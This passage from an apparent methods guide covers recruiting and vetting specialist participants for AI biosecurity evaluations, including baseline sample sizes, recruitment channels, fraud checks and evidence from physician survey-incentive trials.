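According to a caption in the paper, the ± is a standard error. Probably none of the biologists scored between 0.21 and 0.45 on task A, although a reader who mistook the ± for a standard deviation would think that most of them did. The published mean, standard error and percentile ranks fit a group in which seven people scored about zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. To halve the standard error on task A, from 0.12 to 0.06, SecureBio would need 48 people instead of 12, and up to 240 hours of their time instead of 60.

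Excluding refusals, every model scored above the median biologist on all three tasks. On task A, that only required a score above zero, if the pattern above is right. Three models had mean scores of 0.70 to 0.75 on that task, and five of the twelve biologists did at least as well. "Above the median expert" is accurate, but it suggests a much higher score than the models had to beat.

Recruiting another 36 biologists would give a better estimate of how many experts score zero, but it wouldn't explain why they do. Liu and colleagues suspect that their study design lowered scores. It required participants to write code for work that many biologists would do with specialised software or by hand, and several submissions contained programming errors. They also think that early feedback would have helped people on later tasks. A small pilot would have revealed some of these problems. If seven in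 twelve experts score zero, a pilot with four people has a 97% chance of including at least one who does, and the developer can ask that person what went wrong before paying for the rest.

The number of people also depends on how large a difference the developer needs to detect. On task A, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, about five standard errors above the biologists' average, so the developer doesn't need a larger sample to conclude that it beat that average. The weakest result on task C is less clear, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 0.51 ± 0.14 against the biologists' 0.20 ± 0.09. The standard error of the difference is √(0.14² + 0.09²), or about 0.17, so the gap of 0.31 is less than two standard errors. Raising the number of biologists from 9 to 36 would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.15. Running the model 40 times instead of 10 would reduce it to about 0.11 without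 any recruiting.

All of these figures assume that the participants are independent. If 48 biologists come from 12 laboratories, four from each, colleagues will tend to know the same methods and make the same mistakes. To account for this, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.2, the 48 biologists give only as much precision as 30 unrelated ones. A larger sample also does not correct for bias in who agreed to take part.

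Two proposed reporting standards would make such weaknesses easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks evaluators to publish the number of people in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the uncertainty in their scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a justification of the sample size and the smallest effect that the study could detect. Working these out is most useful before recruitment starts, when the developer can still choose a different test if it can't afford the precision it wants.

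### From panel size to invitations

A developer should work out these numbers separately for each field, since extra virologists can't make up for a shortage of chemists. It must also allow for refusals. If 30% of specialists accept, 40 invitations produce 12 participants on average, but the chance of getting fewer is about 44%. For a 90% chance of at least 12, the developer needs to send about 53 invitations, assuming that people decide independently. Some fields have fewer than 53 suitable people. If a field has only 20, about six are likely to accept, and the developer would do better to plan for six from the start and ask each of them for more time.

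## Finding candidates and verifying their expertise

Where a developer looks for specialists affects how many people reply and how many of them have the expertise they claim. A known virologist is fairly likely to answer a personal letter and needs little checking. A public advertisement offering payment can bring thousands of replies, nearly all of them worthless.

### Where candidates come from

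OpenAI (2023) made an early open call for AI testers when it invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, with a deadline of 1 December 2023. The call covered more than two dozen fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology, and applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI wanted demonstrated expertise, no conflicts of interest and a wide geographic spread. Members would be paid and bound by non-disclosure agreements, and might work only five to ten hours a year. The company hoped to build a group it could consult at any stage of development, instead of choosing new people before each release.

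The main advantage of an open call is reaching people nobody at the company has heard of. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries and speaking a total of 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. That variety helps with a model that talks to the public, but much less with a test that needs three people who understand nerve agents and may never visit an AI company's website.

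OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a later open call to safety researchers, still listed the network among the company's methods. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, November 2025) described three arrangements with outsiders: independent laboratories run their own tests, reviewers criticise OpenAI's methods, and panels of experts try the model on problems from their own field. Hiring a laboratory shifts some of the recruiting to that laboratory, which still has to find the specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment most useful in highly specialised or classified areas, and says the supply of assessors is still relatively undeveloped.

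Recruiting from a standing list of vetted people is faster, and an open call can add new people to it. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red teamers and reviewed new applications over two months. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and told past applicants they need not reapply. FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for biology, has an interest form, *Join our evals team!*, for contractors who can work at least five hours a week. These contractors would work about as many hours in a week or two as OpenAI's network asked for in a year, and the role probably suits a doctoral student better than the head of a laboratory.

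Referrals can reveal experience that a CV doesn't show, because a virologist usually knows which colleagues did the experiments in a paper and which only analysed the data. SecureBio pays its contacts $200 for each specialist they recommend who joins and supplies at least five questions good enough to keep. This condition means that nobody profits from recommending unsuitable people, and it caps the referral fee at $40 per retained question. Referred people tend to resemble whoever referred them, which can bias a panel.

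Professional societies have accurate lists and a name that their members trust. *Factors influencing professional life satisfaction among neurologists* reports that the American Academy of Neurology surveyed 1,693 of its members in 2012 and 39.1% replied. By contrast, Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024) emailed addresses from a marketing company for *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*, and about 3% of the delivered emails produced a completed survey from a neurologist. The society's name probably explains only part of that gap, because the Academy also used post and fax, wrote a decade earlier, and asked members about their own working lives. A developer would have to persuade a society to lend its name to research on weapons, and a very narrow subject may not have a society.

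The easiest way to buy specialists' time is through freelance platforms and firms that supply experts. For the weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic contracted participants through the suppliers SepalAI and Mercor. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte with long biosecurity experience graded the plans and red teamed the model over three days. For nuclear testing of the model, where the knowledge itself was secret, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company.

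Nobody seems to have timed these channels against one another, so the speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Channel | Reach | Speed | Main cost | Who it tends to bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Wide | Months | Sorting applications | People who follow AI and are free to apply |
| Standing list | People already vetted | Days | Keeping it current | Experienced testers, often the same ones |
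| Referrals | Colleagues of current members | Weeks | $200 per productive recruit at SecureBio | People from related laboratories |
| Professional society | Most of an organised field | Months | Winning the society's support | Practising members |
| Freelance platform | Wide, but thin in rare subjects | Days | Checking and monitoring | People with spare hours |
| Supplier firm | Whoever the firm can find | Weeks | The firm's margin | Contractors or consultants |

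### How many names it takes to get one tester

A developer loses candidates at every stage between a list of names and finished work. The table below shows how many of 3,000 people would remain at each stage after a mass email. The rates for working addresses, replies and being in the right field come from a survey by Hawa and colleagues. They had 21,753 addresses after removing duplicates, delivered 20,820 emails and received 879 completed surveys, 622 of them from people who said they were neurologists. The other three rates are assumptions.

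| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible names | | 3,000 |
| Address works | 96% | 2,871 |
| Person replies | 4.2% | 121 |
| Person claims to be in the right field | 71% | 86 |
| Checks confirm expertise in the exact subject | 50% (assumed) | 43 |
| Employer and security rules allow it | 50% (assumed) | 21 |
| Person completes the work | 70% (assumed) | 15 |

About one name in 200 becomes a finished tester, so a panel of 12 requires about 2,400 names. A field of 3,000 people could fill one panel and a quarter of a second. Emailing the same people again would probably add few testers, because the 4.2% already reflects up to eight emails over three months and, by the end, a $75 offer to everyone who hadn't yet taken part.

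Even 4.2% may be too high an estimate for longer work, since those neurologists only had to fill in a survey. *Effectiveness of monetary incentives to recruit family physicians as study subjects* reports on an emailed invitation to join a trial of an online course. Of the physicians on the list, 5.0% responded, including those who declined, and 2.0% joined.

Most of the loss in the 3,000-name example happens at the reply stage. Doubling the reply rate would increase the panel from 15 to 30, whereas it would grow only to 21 if every remaining person completed the work. Personal contact is the obvious way to get more replies. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular invited 30 experts through professional networks and similar outreach, and interviewed five of them for about an hour each. At that one-in-six rate, a developer that wrote personally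 to 200 people whose expertise it had already confirmed would get about 33 acceptances. With the same assumptions about permission and completion, about 12 of them would finish the work, which is twelve times as many per name as in the example.

A sample of 30 is very small, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, which would give 5 to 24 testers. Five out of 30 also suggests that the 30% acceptance rate in the earlier example was optimistic. At one in six, a recruiter would need to send nearly 100 invitations, instead of 53, for a 90% chance of at least 12 acceptances.

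### Impostors

Some of the people who fail an expertise check were never specialists. *Enhancing Data Integrity in Online Health Surveys Through Multilayered Security Measures* (Mora Pinzon, Fernandez de Cordova and Lor, 2026) describes a survey of US clinicians that offered a $15 gift card for each completed response. The researchers advertised it through professional organisations' newsletters and websites and through health-care groups on social media. They received 5,886 entries and could verify 40. Automatic rules removed about half of the entries. Most of the rest showed several signs of fraud and needed only a brief look, but 767 needed closer examination, including a check of credentials against the national register of providers or state licensing records. A hidden question meant to trap automated programs caught none.

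The 40 may not include every real clinician who answered, because Mora Pinzon and colleagues could not independently check whether they had rejected any. Results were better in other surveys. *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys* (2025) describes three surveys of Australian clinicians in which 45.5% of the 5,598 people who started either could not be verified or were discontinued, so the share of fraud was presumably lower than that. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a 2025 review in which 18 of 23 online health studies reported fraudulent responses. That proportion is probably too high for online research in general, because researchers who have encountered fraud may be more likely to write about it.

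The more fraud there is in a channel, the better the checks have to be. Suppose a check lets every genuine specialist through and stops 95% of everyone else. Applied to 40 clinicians and 5,846 impostors, it would pass all the clinicians and about 292 impostors, so only 12% of those who passed would be genuine. Applied to the 879 people who completed the neurology survey, of whom 257 were not neurologists, the same check would produce a group that was 98% neurologists. A developer that recruits through an open link therefore needs several independent checks, while one that contacts people it has chosen can manage with fewer.

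These surveys were short, paid automatically and could be answered many times by the same person. Two days of testing that start with a video call are much harder to fake in bulk. The work also pays far more than $15, so it may attract fewer but more careful impostors. Automatic fraud filters won't stop, for example, a real biologist who claims experience in a field they have only read about.

### Checking a candidate step by step

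A developer should do the easiest checks first, starting with identity. It shouldn't rely on contact details the candidate supplied, because anyone can copy a virologist's name and publication list into an application. Writing to the address on the virologist's university page or latest paper will reach the real person. Doctors are easier to check because they appear in licensing registers, which both the American and the Australian researchers used. Virology researchers and penetration testers generally have no equivalent register.

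The next step is to check the CV, as Liu and colleagues did for the biologists who provided the human baseline for ABC-Bench. The reviewer should compare the dates, degrees and employers with public records, and look at what the person contributed to each paper, because the seventh of twelve authors may have run the statistics and never handled a virus.

Credentials are a poor guide to a candidate's subfield. Someone with a doctorate in virology could have spent ten years on plant viruses. The developer can send each candidate a list of specific methods and ask which ones they have personally carried out, how recently, and what usually goes wrong. A specialist on the staff can learn a lot from spending ten minutes discussing the answers with the candidate. If the developer has no such specialist, a trusted outsider could interview every candidate in a few days.

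A paid trial task then tests ability directly. SecureBio uses a contributor's first set of questions this way, and invites people to sign up for more work if the set is suitable for the project. For graders, the trial could be a protocol with errors planted in it. Suppose a specialist catches each error with probability 0.8 and an impostor with probability 0.3. With ten errors and a pass mark of six, 97% of specialists would pass and 5% of impostors would. With five errors and a pass mark of three, 94% of specialists would pass, but so would 16% of impostors. The trial material should be harmless, because the developer doesn't yet know whether it can trust the candidate with anything else.

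Security vetting comes last because it is slow and intrusive, and many candidates will already have dropped out by then. How much is needed depends on what the person will see. Someone answering a questionnaire about laboratory technique needs hardly any. OpenAI's biology bounty requires an application with the person's name, affiliation and experience, followed by a non-disclosure agreement. Expert panels may use a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to answer any request, however harmful, and giving people access to one requires much more care. Even with safeguards, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed its vetting, because the model's skill in biology and hacking could be used to cause harm.

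Passing the expertise checks is no evidence of good intentions, since a person who knows how to make a weapon will do very well on every earlier step. References, employment history and a search for conflicts of interest help assess intentions, and someone other than the technical interviewer should probably judge the results. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, point out that early access to a model can give a red teamer an unfair advantage in research or business. In a small field, many of the best candidates will have a research or commercial interest of this kind, and excluding them all could leave nobody to recruit. Requiring them to disclose their interests and limiting what they can see may be more practical.

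### How strict to be

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "expert" has no agreed definition. They required a doctorate or equivalent experience, while SecureBio's question-writing project required only one year of graduate-level laboratory research, which a second-year doctoral student could have.

SecureBio's one-year requirement for question writers seems low, but it applies a stricter standard to the questions. Even a trained biologist from another field should be unable to answer them after a fairly serious literature search, and other experts review them. A student can write an excellent question about a technique they use every week, and their lack of seniority doesn't matter because reviewers can judge the question on its own. When someone scores how much a model would help a weapons programme, the developer has to rely mostly on that person's judgement. Developers therefore need to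 insist more on credentials when the work is harder to check.

Strict requirements also shrink a panel quickly. In the 3,000-name example, 86 people claimed to be in the right field. If 80% of them meet a one-year experience requirement, about 24 will finish the work after the usual losses. If the developer requires ten years on the exact problem and 10% qualify, three will finish after the same losses. If each of the 24 has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw and they work independently, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them finds it. Each of the three veterans would need a 34% chance for their group to do as well. That may be realistic for a flaw that only a veteran would recognise, but not for most others. For open-ended probing, a developer could therefore accept less experience for most of the panel and reserve a few places for veterans.

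The standard also has to rise as models improve, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. A developer that set its standard two years ago may now have graders who can't recognise important errors.

Some tests need a maximum level of expertise for participants as well as a minimum. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon of whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Participants in the biology scenarios had to have passed at least one relevant college course, but could not have finished a degree in the subject or gained equivalent experience. A maximum is harder to verify than a minimum because candidates can't prove that they don't have a degree, and a graduate who wants the fee can leave theirs off the CV. An overqualified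 person in the group without the model would improve that group's results and hide some of the model's effect. A short knowledge test could catch some overqualified candidates, but others could fail it deliberately.

### Undisclosed AI use

A genuine specialist can still spoil a result by asking a model for help. Liu and colleagues told their biologists not to use AI, then checked using the screenshot feature of Upwork, the freelance platform, and by manually comparing submissions with model-generated answers. Screenshots don't show AI use on a phone, and comparison is more likely to catch copied text than paraphrased ideas. On tasks with one correct answer, an honest expert and a model may also give similar answers.

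One participant who cheats can noticeably change a small baseline. On Fragment Design, the ABC-Bench task labelled A in the earlier table, the 12 biologists averaged 0.33 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94. If one biologist who scored zero had instead submitted an answer as good as Gemini's, the average would have risen to 0.41. This error understates the danger because it makes the model's lead over people look smaller. Several biologists scored zero, and those results are unlikely to have come from a good model, so checks should concentrate on the highest scores. Someone who submitted borrowed work would find it hard to explain one or two of their decisions on a short call.

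Question writers who use language models risk leaking their questions. SecureBio forbids its experts to draft questions with these models, partly to keep the questions out of training data. A grader who pastes a hazardous protocol into a public chatbot creates a similar risk, and may also submit the chatbot's opinion as their own. If two graders do this with the same chatbot, they will agree without having judged the work independently.

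Developers should settle these rules before recruitment starts. *The challenge of fraudulent participation in online nursing research*, which describes dealing with a sudden run of fraudulent responses, recommends planning for fraud when designing a study. In the Australian surveys, the researchers changed the information sheet to warn respondents that they would have to confirm their full names before being paid. An invitation to a specialist can likewise state which tools are allowed and how the developer will check. It can also promise that anyone who admits to using a model will keep the fee, although the developer will discard the score. Losing one $200 baseline does less harm than publishing an average that includes a model's work.

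## What randomized trials with physicians show about payment and contact

Most specialists a developer emails will never reply. Survey researchers have the same problem with physicians and have learned a fair amount about which invitations get answered. They have studied most closely whether to pay people before or after they take part.

### Paying before or after

In *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026) offered 280 American emergency physicians $200 to complete an 11-minute online questionnaire. After an emailed invitation and five email reminders over about five months, only 20 had completed it. The researchers then mailed a hand-signed letter to the homes of 200 of the physicians who had not completed it. Every letter repeated the $200 offer. Some also contained a $2 bill to keep, some contained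 an empty debit card that the researchers would load once the survey was complete, and some contained both.

Over the next four weeks, 8.8% of the physicians who got the letter alone completed the survey, compared with 23.3% of those who also got the empty card, 35.6% of those who also got the $2 bill and 29.1% of those who got both with the letter. All three completion rates were significantly higher than the rate for the letter alone, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

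The percentages fit small groups of 57, 43, 45 and 55 physicians, so the fourfold difference between the letter alone and the $2 bill comes from five physicians responding in one group and sixteen in the other. The bill's true effect could plausibly be a gain of anywhere from 11 to 43 percentage points. Marcus and colleagues write that the bill outperformed the card, but their data don't establish this, since chance could easily produce a 12-point gap between groups of this size. Pooling the groups gives a steadier comparison, with much stronger evidence for the bill than for the card. Of the 100 physicians who received a bill, with or without a card, 32% responded, against 15% of the 100 who received no bill. For the card the figures are 27% and 21%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

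The $2 bills were also cheap. Sending them to 45 people cost $90 and brought in about 12 more completed surveys than the letter alone would have, or about $7.50 per extra survey, on top of the $200 that each respondent earned.

An older trial found a similar pattern with larger gifts. *Getting physicians to respond* (James, Ziegenfuss and colleagues, 2011) varied the third mailing of a paper survey, sent to physicians who had not yet answered. The response rate was 34% when the envelope contained $25 in cash, 20% when it contained a $25 check, and 10% when the check was only promised. Asking for a social security number before sending the promised check gave 8%, too close to 10% to tell apart. Cash is expensive because most recipients keep it and never answer. For every 100 letters, cash cost $2,500 and brought 34 responses, while the promised check cost about $250 and brought 10, so each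 extra response from using cash cost roughly $90.

Personalized checks avoid much of that waste. Wiant, Geisen and colleagues (2018), in *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks*, sent a questionnaire that took about 20 minutes to nearly 3,500 American oncologists. About three quarters of them, chosen at random, got a $50 check with the questionnaire, and the rest were promised one. The response rate was 41% with the check and 29% with the promise. Only 6% of the nonrespondents who were sent a check cashed it, and 16% of the respondents never cashed theirs.

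Based on the number of checks cashed, the prepaid group cost about $48 in checks per completed survey and the promised group $37. Prepayment was still an estimated 30% cheaper overall, because more oncologists answered the first mailing and the researchers needed fewer names and reminders to reach their target. If the researchers had sent cash instead of checks and got the same response, the prepaid group would have cost about $124 in incentives per completed survey.

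Chen, Sprague and colleagues (2016), in *Take the money and run?*, found the same honesty with online gift codes. They sent a $50 code to each of 177 clinicians in their own hospital network and cancelled unused codes after about four months. One of the 62 nonrespondents had used the code, and more than a third of the respondents left theirs unused. The codes cost $3,700 in total, less than the $5,750 it would have cost to pay each respondent $50. The study was not randomized, and people may behave better when the sender is a colleague.

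Promising payment can also have no effect on response rates. In *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates*, Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong (2010) surveyed the United Kingdom's consultant neurologists. The response rate was 71% among those who received a £10 book token with the questionnaire, 54% among those who were promised the token, and 53% among those who were not told about a token.

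The main evidence on the other side comes from a web-only survey. Dykema, Stevenson and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Incentives and Prenotification on Response Rates and Costs*, randomized 3,550 general internists. A letter announcing the survey raised the response rate, but including $2 in the letter did not raise it further. Promises of $50 and $100 produced the highest response rates. This trial was nearly eighteen times the size of the one with emergency physicians, so its null result for the $2 bill deserves considerable weight.

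Both results may be right. In the trial by Marcus and colleagues, the envelope with the bill also held a link and a code to scan, so physicians could start the survey right away. The internists got their $2 with a notice that a survey would come later. If that difference explains the results, a cash gift works only when it arrives with the request. Chance may also have made the effect look larger in the smaller trial.

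Literature reviews mostly favour paying physicians before they respond. Marcus and colleagues cite a 2025 systematic review by VanGeest, Johnson and Kapousouz, *Monetary Incentives in Clinician Surveys*, as showing that unconditional payments raise physicians' response rates. *Methodologies for Improving Response Rates in Surveys of Physicians* (2007), a review of 66 reports, found that even small payments are effective and that token gifts are much less so. The literature review in *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* also favours sending the payment with the survey. In seven of the eight studies it counts, paper brought more responses than other formats such as email, so a developer that recruits only by email may get fewer responses.

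### What a larger offer buys

Hawa and colleagues ran the largest test of payment amount, with five groups of roughly 4,150 delivered emails each. As the promised gift card increased from $0 to $75, survey completion rose from 1.1% to 2.9%. After four reminders, the researchers offered $75 to everyone who had not yet responded. The spending columns below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that everyone who completed the survey took the gift card. They exclude a surprise $10 card that the researchers gave to people in the $0 group.

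| First offer | Completed at that offer | Spending | Cost of each extra completion | Completed after the rise to $75 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 46 | $0 | | 162 | $8,700 |
| $10 | 76 | $760 | $25 | 166 | $7,510 |
| $20 | 86 | $1,720 | $96 | 166 | $7,720 |
| $50 | 104 | $5,200 | $193 | 192 | $11,800 |
| $75 | 119 | $8,925 | $248 | 193 | $14,475 |

The fourth column is the extra spending at each step divided by the extra completions. It rises quickly because a higher offer also goes to everyone who would have accepted the lower one. Raising the offer from $50 to $75 brought in 15 more people, who received $1,125 in total. It also meant another $25 each, or $2,600, for the 104 people who would presumably have taken part for $50. The extra spending was therefore $3,725, or about $248 per extra completion, more than three times the $75 offer.

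The effect of each individual payment increase is uncertain. A difference of 15 completions between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 29, so the last $25 may have produced no additional completions. The comparison between the $0 and $75 groups is more reliable. The $75 group produced 73 more completions, at an average cost of $122 per additional completion, with a reasonable range of about $90 to $185.

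Starting with a low offer and raising it later appears to save money. The group first offered $10 produced 166 completions for about half the cost of the 193 from the group first offered $75, and a difference of that size in completions could be due to chance. Hawa and colleagues suggest the approach for studies with small budgets. It suits a one-off survey of strangers better than a red team, because a developer that wants to rehire the same virologist for later models would be teaching them to ignore the first offer.

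The amount seems to matter more with prepaid checks. Keating, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2008) mailed a survey to 578 physicians in northern California who cared for patients with lung or colorectal cancer. The response rate was 52% with a $20 check and 68% with a $50 check. Each extra response cost $150 to $190, depending on how many nonrespondents cashed their checks. The same increase in payment cost a similar $193 per extra response in the email trial, although response rates were about 25 times as high in the mailed survey.

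During the COVID-19 pandemic, physicians who received a larger gift card responded to a survey only slightly more often. Young, Bover Manderski and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Varying Incentives on Physician Survey Response Rates*, report on a Rutgers survey of 500 internal medicine physicians about tobacco. Half received a $25 coffee-shop gift card with the invitation and half received a $50 card. The response rates were 48.0% and 52.4%, with 64 and 77 completed surveys. The larger card raised the total cost from $9,870 to $16,017, or $473 for each of the 13 extra surveys. Young and colleagues publish no significance test for the difference, and with 250 people in each group it could easily be chance.

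Earlier rounds of the same survey had response rates of about 60%. Young and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the pandemic, though they note that response rates were already declining. When the invitation arrived may have mattered more than the second $25. A developer that writes to virologists during an outbreak can expect a similar drop in responses.

Adding a few dollars to a small incentive can pay for itself. Asch, Christakis and Ubel (1998) compared $2 and $5 bills in a mailed survey. The $5 bill brought a higher response rate, but each response cost about $15 in both groups because people who answer early don't need another mailing. They concluded that a fixed budget is better spent on the incentive in the first mailing than on a third round of reminders.

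A survey researcher with thousands of names wants to minimize the cost of each completed questionnaire, but a developer with 20 names wants to recruit as many of them as it can. Spending $248 or even $473 to get one more person is trivial beside the cost of two days of a specialist's time, so the gain in percentage points matters more to the developer. Raising the payment from $0 to $75 by mass email gained 1.8 points, or about a third of one person in a list of 20. Raising it from $20 to $50 by prepaid check gained about 16 points, or three people. A developer with so few candidates therefore has reason to write to each one individually and to be generous at the start.

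### Choice, credits, gifts and reminders

Some researchers have tried to get more from the same money by letting physicians choose their own payment. Turnbull, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing Physicians to Choose the Value of Compensation for Participation*, emailed 1,850 American intensive care physicians about a five-minute survey. Just under half could claim a gift code for any amount up to $50 after finishing. Their invitation said that only the first 100 respondents would get a code, and asked them to remember that a student was paying for the study from a limited budget. The response rate was 39.2% with this offer and 33.2% without it. The offer also cut the median response time from 6.6 days to 0.8.

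Of the 314 physicians who completed the survey with the offer, 203 claimed nothing, which saved more than $10,000 compared with paying everyone. The other 111 claimed a code, and 80% of them took the full $50, so letting them choose a smaller amount saved only about $700. The trial tested choice, scarcity and the appeal on behalf of a student together, so we can't tell which of them raised the response. A well-funded AI company could hardly make the appeal on behalf of a student.

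Offers that create more work can lower response rates. For *Does an offer for a free on-line continuing medical education (CME) activity*, Viera and Edwards (2012) offered half of about 8,500 physicians two hours of free education credit, which American physicians have to earn, for completing a ten-minute survey. Of those offered the credit, 12.0% responded, compared with 16.6% of the others, and the pattern held in all three specialties and all four regions. To earn the credit, a physician had to read three articles and pass a quiz, which may have seemed like too much extra work. Some may also have suspected that a drug company was behind the offer. A developer that rewards experts with a free course on AI might get the same reaction.

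Cook, Wittich and colleagues (2016) found, in *Incentive and Reminder Strategies to Improve Response Rate for Internet-Based Physician Surveys*, that promising a gift made little difference to the response rate. They emailed nearly 4,000 physicians about a seven-minute survey and told three quarters of them that they could have a free book, worth about $10, at the end. The response rate was 11.6% with the promise and 10.7% without it. Yet about 60% of the physicians who first learned of the book after finishing the survey asked for a copy.

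The same trial tested paper reminders. The response rate was 10.7% with a letter, 9.5% with a postcard and 9.0% with email alone, differences that could also be due to chance. The letter told physicians to find the link in an earlier email, whereas the letter to emergency physicians contained the link, which may explain why letters succeeded elsewhere but not here. Each of six email reminders was followed by a meaningful number of further responses, but Cook and colleagues did not randomize these reminders, so some late respondents might have responded without them.

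Lotteries appeal to researchers because the total cost is fixed in advance. Halpern, Kohn and colleagues (2011) compared them with other payments in three randomized trials and found that lotteries did no better than offering nothing, and worse than an unconditional payment of the same expected value. Donations to charity are also weak. *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner's survey response rates* describes a trial in which £10 in cash roughly tripled the odds that a British general practitioner would respond, while a £10 donation raised them by an estimated 20%, which could be due to chance.

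How easily a person can use the money matters too. In *Comparison of up-front cash cards and checks as incentives for participation*, Pace, Lee and colleagues (2020) sent 303 clinicians either a $50 check or a $50 cash card that worked only after they had emailed the study team. Of those sent a check, 54% responded, compared with 42% of those sent a card. The result is shaky because the researchers alternated the two instead of assigning them at random, and the difference appeared only in Los Angeles and Philadelphia, not in Boston or New York. Still, it suggests that large companies could put specialists off, since their suppliers often have to fill in several forms before they are paid.

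The first obstacle to reaching senior people may be their assistants. Agarwal, Raad and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of a monetary incentive for administrative assistants*, surveyed the chairs of 152 American university departments of medicine and enclosed a $5 gift card for the assistant in half of the envelopes. With the card, 45 of 76 departments responded (59%), compared with 33 of 76 without it (43%, although the paper prints 46%). The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, the cards cost about $32 per extra response, which is very good value for access to a department chair.

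A developer can take less from this because the letter said that the assistant or another member of staff could fill in the survey, and Agarwal and colleagues did not record who did. An assistant can report how a department measures productivity but can't judge whether a model's virology is right, so a developer can at most hope that the assistant will pass the letter to the specialist.

### Why $2 might work

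The usual explanation for why small gifts work is reciprocity, the social norm of returning favours. Most people feel slightly uncomfortable keeping $2 and throwing away the letter that came with it, because they have taken something for nothing. They don't feel this when they ignore a promised payment, since they haven't received anything. Kanaan and colleagues described this as guilt versus greed, and their results fit the guilt explanation, since the same £10 token had an effect only when the researchers sent it rather than promised it.

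Promised payments can increase response if they are large enough. Response rose with the promised amount in the neurologists' email trial, and promises of $50 and $100 worked best with the internists. A promised £10 was perhaps too small to influence British consultants. Payment as a reward explains part of the evidence, but it can't explain why $2 persuaded people who had ignored an offer of $200 six times.

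Attention could explain that, because busy physicians sort their mail in seconds and an envelope with money in it is harder to throw away unread. Marcus and colleagues mention that a $2 bill is a novelty, since Americans seldom see one. Credibility is another possible explanation, because a sender who has already handed over money looks more likely to pay the remaining $200.

The empty debit card helps to separate these explanations. It was worthless unless the physician completed the survey, so it can't have created an obligation to reciprocate, but it was unusual and made the promised payment look real. It raised the response rate by 14.5 points over the letter alone, a little more than half of the 26.8 points that the bill added. Taken at face value, this means about half of the bill's effect would not depend on reciprocity.

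The results from the group that received both objects support the same conclusion. If the bill worked through obligation and the card through attention or credibility, the two gains should roughly add up, and about 50% of that group should have responded, but only 29.1% did. One simple explanation is that both objects mainly got the letter read, so a second object would add little. But with groups this small, chance would produce a shortfall that large about one time in twelve, so a larger trial is needed to test this explanation.

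James and colleagues' results are also easier to explain by attention or convenience than by reciprocity alone. A $25 check is as generous as $25 in cash, but the response rate was 14 percentage points higher with cash. Reciprocity can explain this difference only if people feel no obligation until they cash the check. That is possible, and it would explain why some oncologists neither responded nor cashed their checks. But those oncologists may also have ignored the invitation and never learned that it contained money, a possibility Chen and colleagues raise about their own gift codes.

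A lasting effect would favour reciprocity over novelty as the explanation, since novelty should wear off while a debt remains. After a month, the British neurologists who had not responded got a second questionnaire, with no mention of a token. Of those who had received a token earlier, 24% responded, compared with 17% of those who had never been offered one. Kanaan and colleagues suggest that the reminder revived the guilt. The difference fits reciprocity, but it is based on only 20 respondents in one group and 23 in the other, and is not statistically significant.

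Attention probably accounts for a good part of the effect, and reciprocity for some of the rest. To the extent that a gift works by getting a letter read, it will add little to an invitation that a specialist would read anyway, such as a note from a former colleague. A sense of obligation could help even there, but a gift of $2 or $50 is unlikely to make a specialist feel obliged to do two days of work.

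### From an 11-minute survey to days of testing

The table shows the payments in four of these surveys as hourly rates, based on the expected length of the survey.

| Trial | Length | Payment | Hourly rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues, email stage | 11 minutes | $200 promised | $1,090 | 7% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 5 minutes | up to $50 promised | $600 | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | 15 minutes | $50 in advance | $200 | 65% |
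| Wiant and colleagues | 20 minutes | $50 in advance | $150 | 41% |

The survey that paid the most had the lowest response rate. The surveys differed in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that high pay deters physicians, but it does suggest that low pay wasn't why the emergency physicians didn't respond. Many had probably never read the offer, or didn't believe it. A developer whose emails go unanswered should find out whether anyone is reading them before it raises the fee.

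Prepayment might still help get a first reply. Suppose a developer writes to 60 virologists and asks each for a 20-minute call about a possible project. If they respond as Wiant and colleagues' oncologists did, a promised $50 check would yield about 17 calls and an enclosed one about 25. The extra calls would cost around $75 each, assuming the virologists cash their checks as often as the oncologists did. The enclosed check looks worthwhile if some of the extra people go on to do the work.

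Nobody knows whether the eight extra virologists would agree to two days of testing. They are marginal participants, who may be as willing as the rest once they know what the work is, or may have felt that they owed only 20 minutes. If half of them agree, the developer gains four specialists for about $600. If none do, it has spent the money without gaining any.

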